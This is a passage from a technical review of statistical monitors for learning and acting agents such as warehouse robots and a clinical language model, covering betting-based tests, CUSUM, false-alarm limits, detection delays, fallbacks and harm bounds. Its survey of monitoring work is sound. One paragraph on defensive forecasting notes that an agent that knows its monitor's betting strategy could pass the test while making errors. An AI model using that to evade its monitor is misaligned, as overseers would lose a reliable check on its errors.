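The proof that a conformal test's p-values are independent no longer applies if the test compares each score only with recent ones. In the extreme case, the test compares each score only with the one before it. If the last score was larger than its predecessor, it is probably large, so the next score will be smaller two times in three. A bettor who exploits this pattern gains about 0.057 nats per observation and typically turns one unit into 20 after 53 observations, even though the scores are independent and nothing has changed.

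With a window of 250 scores, the dependence is much weaker. Han and Qu found no excess of alarms on independent scores, but note that no theorem covers their version. The operator can restore the guarantee by letting the comparison set grow, or by keeping the window and using it only to choose her next bet.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a first false alarm, and resetting the wealth after an alarm doesn't change that. But each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. An operator who can accept occasional false alarms can use an e-detector and state an average run length. For a 5% limit that covers every restart, she can instead raise the threshold with each new bet. A threshold of 20 × k × (k + 1) for bet number k, which gives 40, 120 and 240 for the first three bets, keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

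### Combining tests that use different information

An operator can average e-processes and keep the false-alarm guarantee if they are all fair to someone with the same information. A direct bet is fair to someone who sees the raw results, but a conformal martingale is only guaranteed to be fair to someone who sees nothing but the conformal p-values. Someone who also sees the raw results can stop when the conformal bet has just done well, so averaging the two can break the guarantee.

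Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated independent outcomes that were 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the conformal wealth at stopping averaged 1.39, but an e-value can average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A universal inference e-process, which is valid for someone who sees the raw results, averaged 0.25. Averaging the two wealths would not produce an e-process either.

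The simple alarm rule is still valid. The probability that the conformal wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5% whatever else the operator can see, because her decision to stop doesn't change the highest value the wealth would reach if the test kept running. Running the two tests side by side, each with its own threshold of 40, is therefore still valid too.

If she wants a single measure of evidence, Choe and Ramdas show how to convert the conformal wealth first. With m for its highest value so far, one valid conversion is

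(m − 1 − ln m) / (ln m)².

The result is an e-process for someone who sees the raw data, so she can average it with the direct bet's wealth. The conversion shrinks the conformal wealth sharply at practical thresholds. A peak of 20 becomes 1.8, and the peak has to reach about 950 to become 20. If the direct bet has lost everything, the conformal wealth must reach about 2,400 before the average reaches 20. A separate threshold of 40 for each wealth is therefore better for an operator who only needs an alarm.

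The same problem affects the 96 sets of spaced scores. Each set uses different information, so Han and colleagues don't claim that the plain average of the sets' wealth is anytime-valid.

### Many monitors

The 5% limit applies to each robot separately, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a fleet can be much higher. If 50 robots work independently and each has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Raising each robot's threshold from 20 to 50 × 20 = 1,000 keeps this chance to at most 5%, even if the robots' results depend on one another. For a robot whose success rate is 0.8, the higher threshold increases the first-order delay from 67 grasps to 156.

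An operator with a large fleet may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), an overview, explains that limiting this rate over an unlimited period conflicts with fast detection, because the thresholds have to rise with time and late changes therefore take longer to find. It also describes an alternative criterion, "error over patience", which allows more errors the longer the monitors run.

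*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives a method that meets this criterion. The method runs one e-detector for each stream and applies a multiple-testing rule to all their values at each step. Suppose the operator runs 50 robots for 1,000 grasps each and wants, on average, at most 5% of the robots she flags to be sound. Under one standard rule, she can flag k robots if each of their detectors has reached 1,000,000/k. A robot that goes wrong alone takes about 311 grasps to reach the threshold, while ten that go wrong together take about 259 each.

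The bets must also be fair given the combined history of all the streams. Suppose two robots pick from the same crate, and neither model can tell when the objects are wet. If the first robot starts to drop things, the second probably will too. A prediction of 0.9 may be right given the second robot's own record but wrong given both records. An operator who watches both robots to decide where to bet or when to stop could get more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

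### Running the deployed code on data that satisfy the null

Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor before relying on its guarantee. The operator repeatedly runs the monitor's deployed code on data known to satisfy the null hypothesis, each time for as many steps as it will run in practice, and counts the runs that raise an alarm.

For the direct bet against the robot's 0.9, she can simulate 1,000 long runs in which each grasp succeeds with probability 0.9. The actual false-alarm probability is between 2.5% and 5%, so roughly 25 to 50 runs should raise an alarm. If 150 do, the code probably has a leak. If none do, the wealth may be stuck at zero.

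A small number of runs can miss a moderate fault. If the true false-alarm probability were 8%, 60 runs would show three alarms or fewer about 28% of the time. Han and Qu say their 60 runs can't certify that the limit holds.

The operator should also run the whole system, including the part that learns, on synthetic data without drift. Han and Qu's monitor passed the first check, but the whole system raised its first alarm within 67 steps in all 60 runs. They also recommend reporting the number of alarms on clean real data. A count far above the limit shows that the null hypothesis doesn't describe the deployed stream.

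Standard tests for serial dependence are a poor substitute for these counts. On the weather series, one enormous error kept such a test from detecting correlation among the remaining errors, yet the monitor raised between 115 and 277 alarms per run. In the follow-up's synthetic data, when the adapter started with the true noise level, the dependence test rejected independence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2 of them.

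Some false alarms will occur even if the monitor passes every check. Han and Qu note that none of the alternative methods they considered includes a response that keeps the loss from a false alarm bounded. The operator can at least measure that loss by triggering the response at random times on a healthy robot.

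## What have trials with learning and acting agents found?

Most of the experiments so far tested forecasts that no agent acted on. Testing an agent at work is harder because its model may still be learning and its actions determine which observations reach the test. Ng and Ciletti ran betting tests on a predictor that learns but doesn't act. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, researchers have run change detectors, mostly CUSUM and similar methods, on simulated agents that act.

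### A predictor that learns from every bit

Context tree weighting (CTW) predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last few bits. One simple rule of this kind has three branches:

- If the last bit was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last two bits were 1 and then 0, the probability is 0.3.
- If the last two bits were both 0, it is 0.5.

CTW averages over every such rule that looks back at most D bits, giving more weight to rules that have predicted well. Each branch keeps its own counts, and after *a* zeros and *b* ones it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Researchers have used versions of CTW to approximate AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a mixture of all computable models of its environment.

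If the source has a finite memory, CTW can go wrong in a lasting way either because it looks back too few bits or because the source changes. Ng and Ciletti propose three bettors to distinguish these cases. One places the power bet on the model's PITs, and the other two use transformers, one betting on the PITs and the other on conformal p-values. If the power bettor's wealth passes its threshold, the software restarts CTW. If both transformer bettors pass theirs, CTW starts looking back one bit further.

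The diagnosis works only after a burn-in period, because a bettor can profit from the early predictions of a model that is learning correctly. For example, if two branches are always followed by a 1, a bettor who knew this would have more than 50 units after 17 visits to each branch.

The proposed algorithm has no burn-in period, so, as Ng and Ciletti acknowledge, it would reset or deepen the model before the model had enough data to learn. As written, the algorithm also leaves the bettors' wealth unchanged after a repair, so one alarm could cause a reset at every step until the wealth fell below the threshold.

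Their proof sketch for the power bet shows only that the bet's expected payoff on a stable source approaches 1 as CTW settles. The expected payoff may still exceed 1 slightly at every step, so the sketch doesn't provide a lifetime limit on false alarms.

#### A reversed pattern and a hidden one

In the first main experiment, the source repeated a 12-bit pattern such as 110010111000, then switched to the reverse of that pattern at step 200. The CTW model could look back only three bits. That is enough to learn half of this pattern. For example, 110 is always followed by 0, but 100 is followed once by 1 and once by 0 in each cycle. (Looking back five bits would be enough to predict every bit.)

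The reversal contradicts some of what the model has learned. Before it, 010 and 101 were always followed by 1, and afterwards they are always followed by 0. By step 200, the model has seen each about 17 times, so its three-bit branches give the new outcome a probability of about 3%. The power bet makes money from surprises like this, and over 20 runs it detected the reversal. A bet on serial dependence won far more money but could not reliably detect the reversal, because its winnings came from the model's short memory, a flaw present from the start.

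The dependence bet also needs the right lag. In a separate experiment with the same pattern and no reversal, bets on lags of 4 to 11 steps detected no fault in the three-bit model, but adding a bet on a lag of 12 did.

The second main experiment used a pattern that bets on pairs of bits cannot easily detect. After 20 random bits, each new bit was 1 if an odd number of the bits 4, 13 and 17 places earlier were 1. To a model that looks back three bits, the sequence looks like coin tosses. A transformer that could see the last 20 PITs found the pattern in most of the 20 runs, but only after more than 1,000 steps. It spent nearly all of those steps learning, since a bettor who already knew the pattern could almost double her money at each step and would pass 20 units in about five steps.

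Ng and Ciletti also tried a source that produced 5% ones, apart from a burst of 20 ones in a row after step 100. At step 200 the share of ones rose to 80%. They suggest that an operator could tune the thresholds of a direct bet and a conformal bet so that the burst raised no alarm but the later change did. However, a source with 5% ones would produce such a burst with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so an alarm for the burst would be a correct rejection. Ville's guarantee also doesn't cover a threshold chosen by looking at the plots.

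All of these experiments were prediction tasks in which no agent chose actions. They show how the bettors' wealth changed, but they don't measure a false-alarm rate or test the rule for resetting and deepening the model.

### CUSUM on a learned model of movement

An earlier method, from *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021), did monitor the predictive model of an acting agent. The researchers tested it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Five neural networks together predicted a normal distribution for the next values of the robot's 17 position and speed measurements and its reward. During a run, the researchers disabled or reversed a joint, added a headwind or changed the speed the robot had to reach.

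The software keeps a separate model for each set of conditions it has learned to recognise. At every step, CUSUM adds up how much better each stored model predicts than the current one. If a joint fails again, the model from the first failure soon proves the better predictor, and the robot switches to that model and to the policy (the rule for choosing actions) it learned at that time. The software uses a separate statistic to detect conditions that none of the stored models fit, and then starts a new model.

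In the plotted runs, the statistics crossed the threshold only a few steps after a change, though the researchers give no table of delays. When the robot first met new conditions, its reward fell because it had to learn a new model. When similar conditions returned after about 160,000 steps, it reused its old policy and its reward was close to the best possible. In another test, conditions changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. The robot's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that already knew the best policies and detected every change immediately.

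#### How far the guarantee reaches

Alegre and colleagues set the threshold for Half-Cheetah at 100 nats. If the distributions before and after a change were known exactly, this would guarantee an average run length of at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ steps. But the robot has to learn its models, so this guarantee doesn't apply directly. The software starts testing only after a warm-up period, and it estimates the model's remaining uncertainty from disagreement among the five networks. Alegre and colleagues don't report how often false alarms occurred in the experiments.

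The check for new conditions has a further problem. As the paper defines it, the alternative forecast is centred two standard deviations away from the value the robot has just observed, so the bet depends on its own outcome. The log payoff for Half-Cheetah works out as

½ Σ (z² − 4),

where z is the current model's error in standard deviations and the sum runs over the 18 predicted quantities. If the model is right and the errors are normal, this averages −27 per step, so false alarms should still be very rare. But the expected payoff is infinite, when a fair bet needs it to be 1. The proof of the average run length therefore doesn't cover this check.

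The formula also explains why the alarms were so fast. If the errors are typically three times as large as the model expects, the statistic rises by 45 at each step and passes 100 on the third. If they are typically less than twice as large, the statistic tends to fall, however long the change lasts. This fits the headwind result, where the software treated the wind as part of the normal conditions. Alegre and colleagues say that the wind barely changed the robot's movements and that one policy worked well with or without it, so little reward was lost. But an operator who wanted to know whether the model's probabilities were correct would still have missed the change.

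### The best policy for reward can hide a change

An agent's choice of actions can make a change harder to detect. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a simulated warehouse that holds up to five items. Each morning the agent orders stock, and customers then buy what they want until it runs out.

If demand is low, the agent earns most by keeping little in stock, because each unsold item costs money. But when only two items are in stock, a day with demand for two looks the same as a day with demand for five. Suppose average demand rises from two items a day to four. With two items in stock each morning, a day's sales provide 0.25 nats of evidence of the change on average. With five, they provide 0.67 nats. A bettor who knew both demand rates would take about 12 days to turn one unit of money into 20 with two items in stock,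 and between four and five days with five.

The agent in the experiment had no model of demand. It learned which orders earned the most reward and ran a version of CUSUM on its daily reward. CUSUM raised an alarm when the average reward moved far enough from its earlier level. Chen and colleagues compared the reward-maximising policy with one that kept the warehouse full. The table gives some of the average delays.

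| Average daily demand | Delay with a full warehouse (days) | Delay with the reward-maximising policy (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, falling to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| 3, falling to 1 | 49 | 165 |
| 2, rising to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 1.5, rising to 3.5 | 13 | 95 |
| 2, rising to 3 | 63 | 344 |

The false-alarm rate was about 1% or lower in every case. The size of the advantage depends on how the operator tunes the detector. When the researchers set the statistic to start rising at a smaller change in reward, the delays for the fall from 3 to 1 were 17.5 and 22 days, so the full warehouse made little difference.

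Chen and colleagues use two thresholds because always keeping the warehouse full would waste money. When the statistic passes the lower threshold, the agent fills the warehouse to collect better evidence. It returns to its usual policy if the statistic falls, and learns a new policy if the statistic reaches the upper threshold. In simulations, this method earned more total reward than a single-threshold detector, because the benefit of faster detection outweighed the cost of the extra stock.

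The false-alarm figures cover only the 400 days between day 600, when the agent finished measuring its normal reward, and day 1,000, when demand changed. If false alarms continued at 1% per 400 days, the chance of at least one in 10,000 days would be 22%. The detector also tests only the average reward, so an alarm doesn't show which prediction about the warehouse has become wrong.

The same trade-off applies to bets against a predictive model. Suppose a robot succeeds with 95% of boxes and 90% of bottles, so it picks only boxes. Making every twentieth grasp a bottle would cause about one extra dropped object per 400 grasps, but it would let a bettor detect gripper wear that affects only bottles.

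### Probing on a schedule

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) builds this kind of probing into the agent's schedule. The agent works in episodes of fixed length. In most episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm chooses the actions. At regular intervals, the software runs a probing episode in which the agent acts at random. The software uses the results only to look for changes and never passes them to the learning algorithm.

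For every combination of state, action and step, the software keeps one record of rewards and further records of which state came next. After each new entry, a generalised likelihood ratio detector tests whether the record's average has changed. If the test statistic passes a threshold for any record, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again.

Part of the case for random probing is a proof by Gerogiannis and colleagues that, in the worst case, DARLING loses no more reward than the best possible method, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes an efficient learning algorithm, a suitable detector, random actions that reach every state often enough, and changes far enough apart to detect. For problems with too many states to visit, they give a second version that probes a smaller set of representative situations.

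#### Did the detector ever raise an alarm?

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated tasks, including mazes and chains of correct choices with a reward at the end. Each run had 50,000 episodes, with an average of 659 changes in the harshest setting. DARLING earned more total reward than every competing method in all the tasks with sudden changes, and it still performed well under gradual drift. The results don't include detection delays or false-alarm counts, and almost every run violated the theorem's assumptions.

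The paper's own formula raises doubts about what produced these rewards. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the share of episodes used for probing before the first restart is

√(SAH) / [2√T (ln T)²].

One of the tasks, a combination lock, has ten states, two actions and five steps per episode. If the logarithm is natural, the formula gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run. Each probing episode adds at most one entry to any record. But reaching the stated threshold takes at least 14 entries, even if the outcomes switch from all zeros to all ones.

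With these settings, the detector could not have raised an alarm in the combination-lock task. Either the software probed more often than the formula implies, or the high reward came from the underlying learning algorithm without any restarts. A count of the restarts would show which explanation is right. Most tasks in the second group use ten features to describe each situation, and for these the corresponding formula gives only four probing episodes in 50,000.

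Gerogiannis and colleagues make a similar criticism of MASTER, an earlier method that looks for changes by checking whether the agent earns less reward than its learning algorithm guarantees. They calculate that even in their simplest settings, MASTER would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm. They also find an error in the proof of its performance. An agent can therefore earn a high reward in a changing environment even if its change detector never raises an alarm, so reward alone is weak evidence that the detector works.

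### Testing rewards without a model

Some monitors test whether the agent still performs as well as it used to, without using its predictions. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) designed such a test in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* for an agent whose policy is fixed after training. The null hypothesis is that the agent's rewards have the same averages and correlations as in a reference set of earlier episodes.

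The difficulty is that rewards within an episode are neither independent nor equally variable. In one simulated robot, Half-Cheetah again, rewards remained correlated for hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor estimate these correlations from the reference set and use them to weight each step. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are

**1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹.

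If the steps are independent, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance. Suppose an episode has two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both averages by 1. The plain total falls by 2, or about 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted total falls by about one full standard deviation, so a test that uses it needs roughly 1/25 as many episodes for the same evidence. The weights are optimal if the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers every step's average by the same amount. If the rewards aren't normally distributed but the drop is still equal, the weighted test is at least as powerful as the unweighted one in long records.

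The test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, which matters if one episode is a whole car journey. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by repeatedly resampling reference episodes and calculating how often a healthy agent's test statistic would fall below it. The operator chooses the chance of a false alarm over a stated number of episodes, so the test does not limit that chance over the agent's lifetime. The guarantee also depends on a representative reference set. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for Half-Cheetah.

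The method was tested on a pendulum, Half-Cheetah and a simulated humanoid after changes to features such as gravity, the robot's mass or the penalty for moving. In the reported results, resampling kept false alarms under control, and the weighted test detected deterioration faster and more often than three other tests, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

This is good evidence for monitoring rewards, but reward can fall even when the agent's model is correct. If a warehouse starts handling heavier objects, a robot may correctly predict that it will drop more of them. The reward test should then raise an alarm, but a test that bets against the robot's predictions should not.

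### Which claims rest on experiment?

These studies differ in what they test and in whether they measured false alarms.

| Study | What the monitor tests | Does the agent act? | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Ciletti | each current prediction, or the order of the prediction errors | no | none reported |
| Alegre and colleagues | a learned model against alternatives | yes | none reported |
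| Chen and colleagues | the average reward | yes | about 1% over 400 days |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues | average rewards and the frequency of each next state | yes | none reported |
| Greenberg and Mannor | the pattern of rewards from a fixed policy | yes | kept to the chosen level |

The simulations support the claims that a learned model can reveal a large change within a few steps and that an agent's policy can greatly delay detection. They also show that an operator can monitor an agent's rewards without a model. But none of these five studies tests the lifetime false-alarm limit for bets against an acting agent's predictions. That limit rests on Ville's inequality and on the fact that the probabilities of the agent's actions cancel in the likelihood ratio.

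Researchers could test it by extending the simulation check for a direct bet. They would let a simulated robot with a correct model see the bettor's wealth when choosing its actions, and check that no more than about 5% of runs raise an alarm. They could then wear down the robot's gripper and measure how long the alarm takes under its usual policy and under several probing schedules.

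## Does the alarm come before the harm?

A test that bets on dropped objects can raise an alarm only after the robot has dropped some. If the losses at each step are independent, the expected extra harm before the alarm is the average delay multiplied by the extra harm per step. At a true success rate of 0.8, the robot makes about 67 grasps before the alarm and drops about 13 objects, roughly seven more than the model predicted.

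The table repeats this calculation for other success rates, with a 5% false-alarm limit and a bettor who knows the true rate.

| True success rate | Grasps before the alarm | Extra drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 67 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 245 | 12 |
| 0.89 | 5,500 | 55 |

A small error causes more total damage before the alarm than a large one. Halving the error halves the extra drops per grasp, but it also cuts the evidence per grasp to about a quarter, so the alarm takes about four times as many grasps and the total number of extra drops roughly doubles. The lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues means that no other test with a 5% limit on false alarms can reduce these averages by much.

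### Choosing the threshold by cost

A lower threshold saves more objects but causes more needless handovers. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting thresholds by explicitly trading off missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of human reviewers.

Suppose a drop costs $20, a needless handover costs $500, and the operator thinks that one robot in ten has a true success rate of 0.8 while the rest match the model. Each nat of evidence takes 1/0.0444 grasps, which bring 2.25 extra drops. Her expected cost per robot is then about

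0.9 × α × $500 + 0.1 × 2.25 × $20 × ln(1/α).

This is smallest at

α = (0.1/0.9) × 2.25 × ($20/$500) = 0.01,

which corresponds to an alarm threshold of 100.

| α | Needless handovers | Extra drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $22.50 | $13.50 | $36.00 |
| 0.01 | $4.50 | $20.70 | $25.20 |
| 0.001 | $0.45 | $31.10 | $31.60 |

The conventional 5% would be too lenient here. If a drop cost $2,000, the formula would give α = 1, so the operator should not let the robot work while she waits for evidence. The calculation depends on her guess about how many robots are faulty, but the false-alarm guarantee doesn't.

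A cheaper response justifies a lower threshold. If slowing the robot down costs $25, the same formula gives α = 0.2, so the robot should slow down when the wealth reaches 5, after about 36 grasps. *Assured autonomy* describes a similar series of responses, in which a breach first restricts the system's actions, a persistent breach switches it to a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person's approval.

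If the monitor restarts after each alarm, the operator can instead balance the cost per grasp of needless checks against that of extra drops. Suppose a technician's check costs $10 and a gripper wears out about once in 10,000 grasps. The best threshold is then about 2,200, which allows four or five needless checks for each real fault and about 17 extra drops before the real alarm.

### What the log-loss limit covers

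The logarithm of the wealth is the model's total log loss minus the rival's. A 5% test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, so until then the model's total loss is less than ln 20, or 3.0 nats, above the rival's. This holds on every record, whatever process generated the data.

For a rival that always forecasts 0.8, the limit allows at most 18 drops in the first 100 grasps without an alarm. Over a very long record, it allows drops on up to 14.5% of grasps, because at that rate the model and the rival predict equally well. The limit depends on the rival. If the operator chose one that predicts badly, the model could make large errors and still stay well within 3.0 nats of it.

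The limit also doesn't depend on how harmful a drop is. The log loss would be the same whether the 18 objects were cardboard boxes or flasks of acid, as long as the model gave every grasp the same probability of success in both cases. A model can also predict frequent harm correctly. If the model and the rival both give a bottle a 50% chance of breaking, the robot can break every second bottle without changing the wealth, so an operator who wants to limit breakages needs a risk test.

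### A disaster that should be rare

Suppose the robot carries flasks of acid. Its model gives a spill a probability of 0.0001 per step, but the true probability is 0.001. A bettor who knows this multiplies her wealth by 10 after a spill and by about 0.9991 after a step without one. Her wealth falls slightly at each step until the first spill, which leaves her with less than 10 units, still short of 20.

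The second spill is enough to raise the alarm if it comes within the first 1,787 steps, which happens about 53% of the time. Otherwise the bettor needs at least three spills. The divergence is 0.0014 nats per step, so every valid 5% test needs at least 2,100 steps on average, and we expect two spills in that time. The bettor overshoots the threshold and averages about 2,750 steps.

If she bet more aggressively, with a rival forecast of 0.01, a single spill would take her past 20 units, but only if the spill came within about 160 steps. Whatever she bets, a record without spills is no evidence that spills are too frequent, so a useful alarm based on spills alone can't come before the first spill.

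The operator can get evidence of safety in advance by reversing the bet and running the robot with flasks of water. About 3,300 steps without a spill would reject a spill probability of 0.001 or more at the 5% level, provided the robot handles water and acid the same way.

### Testing near misses instead

One reply is that disasters usually have frequent precursors, which the operator can test. *Assured autonomy* lists the rate of near misses among the signals worth monitoring. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that declining grasp quality or more frequent human intervention can reveal a shrinking safety margin even when no single event counts as a failure.

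Suppose every spill begins with a slip, and the gripper normally catches 99 slips in 100. The model gives a slip a probability of 0.01, and therefore gives a spill 0.0001. If the gripper's rubber has worn and the true slip rate is 0.1, a bet on slips gains 0.144 nats per step on average. The average delay before the alarm is between 21 and 37 steps, and the chance of a spill in that time is at most about 4%, so the alarm nearly always comes before the harm.

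This works because the fault that causes spills also causes slips. Suppose instead that the rubber is fine but the mechanism that catches slipping flasks has jammed, so that one slip in ten becomes a spill. The spill rate is again 0.001, but slips are no more frequent than predicted, so the slip test has nothing to detect. The operator could bet on the share of slips that end in a spill, but slips come only once in 100 steps, so she would again need about 2,100 steps and two spills.

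Near-miss tests rest on an assumption about how disasters happen, and the operator needs evidence for it from outside the test. She also needs sensors that reliably record slips. The test will miss any disaster that has no precursor.

### Late outcomes and slow responses

All these delays are longer if the operator doesn't learn each outcome immediately. If the robot makes 1,000 grasps a day and damage reports arrive a day late, it makes another 1,000 grasps before she sees the result that triggers the alarm. At a success rate of 0.8, that adds about 100 extra drops to the original seven, so faster inspection saves far more objects than better betting. Podkopaev and Ramdas let their monitor process outcomes in batches, which is convenient but also delays the alarm until the end of a batch.

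Harm also continues after the alarm until someone acts on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored condition have a required response and a deadline, because an alarm is useless once nobody can intervene safely. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that detection alone cannot prevent harm.

A person has time to deal with a worn gripper, since the fault lasts for days and each drop is minor. But a person can't take over from a robot in the half-second after a flask starts to slip, so for faults that fast the robot needs a fallback that is ready before the alarm.

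*Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug towards an area that has become restricted. Putting the mug down is a sensible fallback if a suitable surface is within reach, but the robot can't assume that one is. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds the need for an available fallback into model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner looks a short way ahead and replans at every step. The planner accepts a plan only if it comes with a feasible fallback. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback from the previous step.

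The paper proves that the system then stays within its safety constraints both before and after the alarm, provided that such a plan exists at the start and the system follows the assumed dynamics. That last condition is in doubt if the alarm is evidence against the model that predicts those dynamics. *Physical AI* warns that one faulty sensor or model can invalidate both the original action and the fallback, so the fallback should depend on as little of the suspect model as possible.

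Retraining addresses the cause but takes longer. Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021), in *Protected probabilistic classification*, describe the "awkward gaps" between a change and its detection, and between detection and the arrival of a retrained model. If retraining takes two days, the robot makes 2,000 more grasps and about 200 extra drops unless someone stops it. Ng and Ciletti suggest storing earlier models and trying those first, which would shorten the second gap when old conditions return. An automatic response can also make things worse, as it did for the adapter that learned faster after every alarm.

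### Using the bets to correct the forecast

Vovk, Petej and Gammerman instead improve the predictions before any alarm, by giving more weight to a rival's forecasts as bets based on those forecasts make money against the model.

For the robot, start with equal weights on the model's 0.9 and the rival's 0.8. If W is the rival's wealth against the model, the protected forecast is

(0.9 + 0.8W) / (1 + W).

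After 20 grasps with 6 failures, W is 12.3, still below the test's threshold of 20, but the forecast is 0.81, so the robot is already planning for nearly the right failure rate. After 100 grasps with 10 failures, W is 0.026 and the forecast is back to almost 0.90.

The protected forecast assigns each record the average of the probabilities that the model and the rival assign to it. Its total log loss is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above the lower of their two totals. If an operator instead uses the unprotected model and waits for a 5% alarm, the model's total log loss can exceed the rival's by up to 3.0 nats before the alarm.

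The full method keeps half the initial weight on the original model and divides the rest among many corrections. Each correction shifts or stretches the model's log-odds, and the software keeps moving a little weight among the corrections to follow further changes. The method's loss still never exceeds the original model's by more than 0.69 nats.

The main experiment used 45,211 telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank. A random forest trained on the first 10,000 calls, 3.5% of which led to a sale, then predicted the outcomes of the rest, 14% of which led to a sale. Protection cut its average log loss from 0.47 to 0.26 nats per call. The unprotected model was a weak baseline, since even a constant forecast of 14%, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.40. On a second dataset, about whether electricity prices would rise or fall, protection reduced wrong predictions from 9,184 to 5,846.

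Vovk and colleagues found that protection still helped when they shuffled the customer information, making it useless for prediction. Much of the benefit therefore came from following changes in the overall rate of sales. The benefit was smaller when the method received the outcome of only one call in 100, and it nearly vanished on the electricity data.

A better forecast doesn't repair the gripper, so it reduces harm only if the planner uses it, for example by choosing a slower grip when the forecast falls. The operator should also keep betting against the original model, as with any forecast that adapts.

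*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proves that for any betting strategy that varies continuously with the forecast, a forecaster who knows the strategy can choose forecasts that prevent it from ever making money. Essentially, the forecaster looks for the probability at which the bettor would stake nothing. These forecasts are only guaranteed to withstand that one strategy, so an agent that knew its monitor's strategy in advance might pass the test while making errors that other bettors would catch.

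### Acting only after the evidence is in

Unlike the methods so far, which let the agent act until there is evidence against it, *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) requires evidence in the agent's favor before it acts. The paper's main example is a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions. An automatic checker looks for errors such as wrong doses, and a contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail the check.

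The system scores its confidence in each answer, for instance by generating several answers and measuring how much they agree. For each of 15 confidence cutoffs, it tests the hypothesis that answers meeting the cutoff fail the check too often. An answer that passes the check raises the wealth, and one that fails lowers it. The system certifies a cutoff once its wealth is high enough. It releases only answers that meet the most permissive certified cutoff, and releases nothing until it has certified one.

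Certification can be slow. With an overall error limit of 5%, each of the 15 tests has to grow from one unit to 600. At a 5% failure limit, the paper's cautious betting rule would need about 2,300 flawless answers to do that. Khosravi and Huo therefore start the bets on earlier calibration data.

The experiments used eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, on which the models failed between 5% and 34% of the time. Across 480 test streams, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. In the main comparison, the system released between 29% and 72% of answers. Five simpler online methods exceeded the limit in every run of that comparison, while a cautious offline method stayed within it but released nothing on six of the eight sets. In 100 further runs with models that kept learning, the failure rate again stayed within the limit,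 although these runs reused shuffled data from only five experiments.

Khosravi and Huo also arranged the questions in 16 difficult orders to imitate changing conditions. The system again broke no limits, but in nine of the 16 cases it released no answers at all. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the method avoids complete refusal in every setting. Refusing may have been right, but a hospital would need another source of answers.

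The theorem is weaker than these results. It allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers, so it does not rule out an early cluster of errors. In the basic version, certificates are permanent, which is safe only if the model doesn't get worse. Another version cancels them on a schedule, and each restart requires about 100 to 400 rounds of fresh evidence.

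This approach would be harder to use with a robot than in a hospital. The hospital can check an answer without releasing it, and the method uses those checks to certify new cutoffs. A robot has to try a grasp to find out whether it fails, so it would have to collect its first evidence on harmless objects or in a fenced area.

### Bounding the harm before acting

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that can reject an action even before the first accident. The system keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and it refuses the action if the highest of these probabilities is above the limit.

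The guarantee uses the same argument as Ville's inequality. If one theory on the list is true, 1 divided by its current probability is not expected to rise, so the chance that its probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If the cutoff for plausible theories is low enough, the system keeps the true one at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then at least the true probability of harm.

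Suppose the robot's list has two theories. The first gives a success rate of 0.9 and has a starting probability of 0.99, and the second gives a success rate of 0.8 and has a starting probability of 0.01. For a 5% limit that also covers the second theory, the cutoff must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The second theory starts above that cutoff, so the robot puts the chance of a drop at 20% from the start. If the operator allows at most 15% for glass, the robot refuses to touch glass even before it has dropped anything. In the acid example, a theory that gives spills a probability of 0.001 could likewise stop the robot before the first spill.

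The drawback is that the robot is cautious even when it is in fact sound. If the true rate is 0.9, it would take about 82 grasps to make the 0.8 theory implausible, and the robot can't make them while it refuses to grasp. Someone else would have to supply the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

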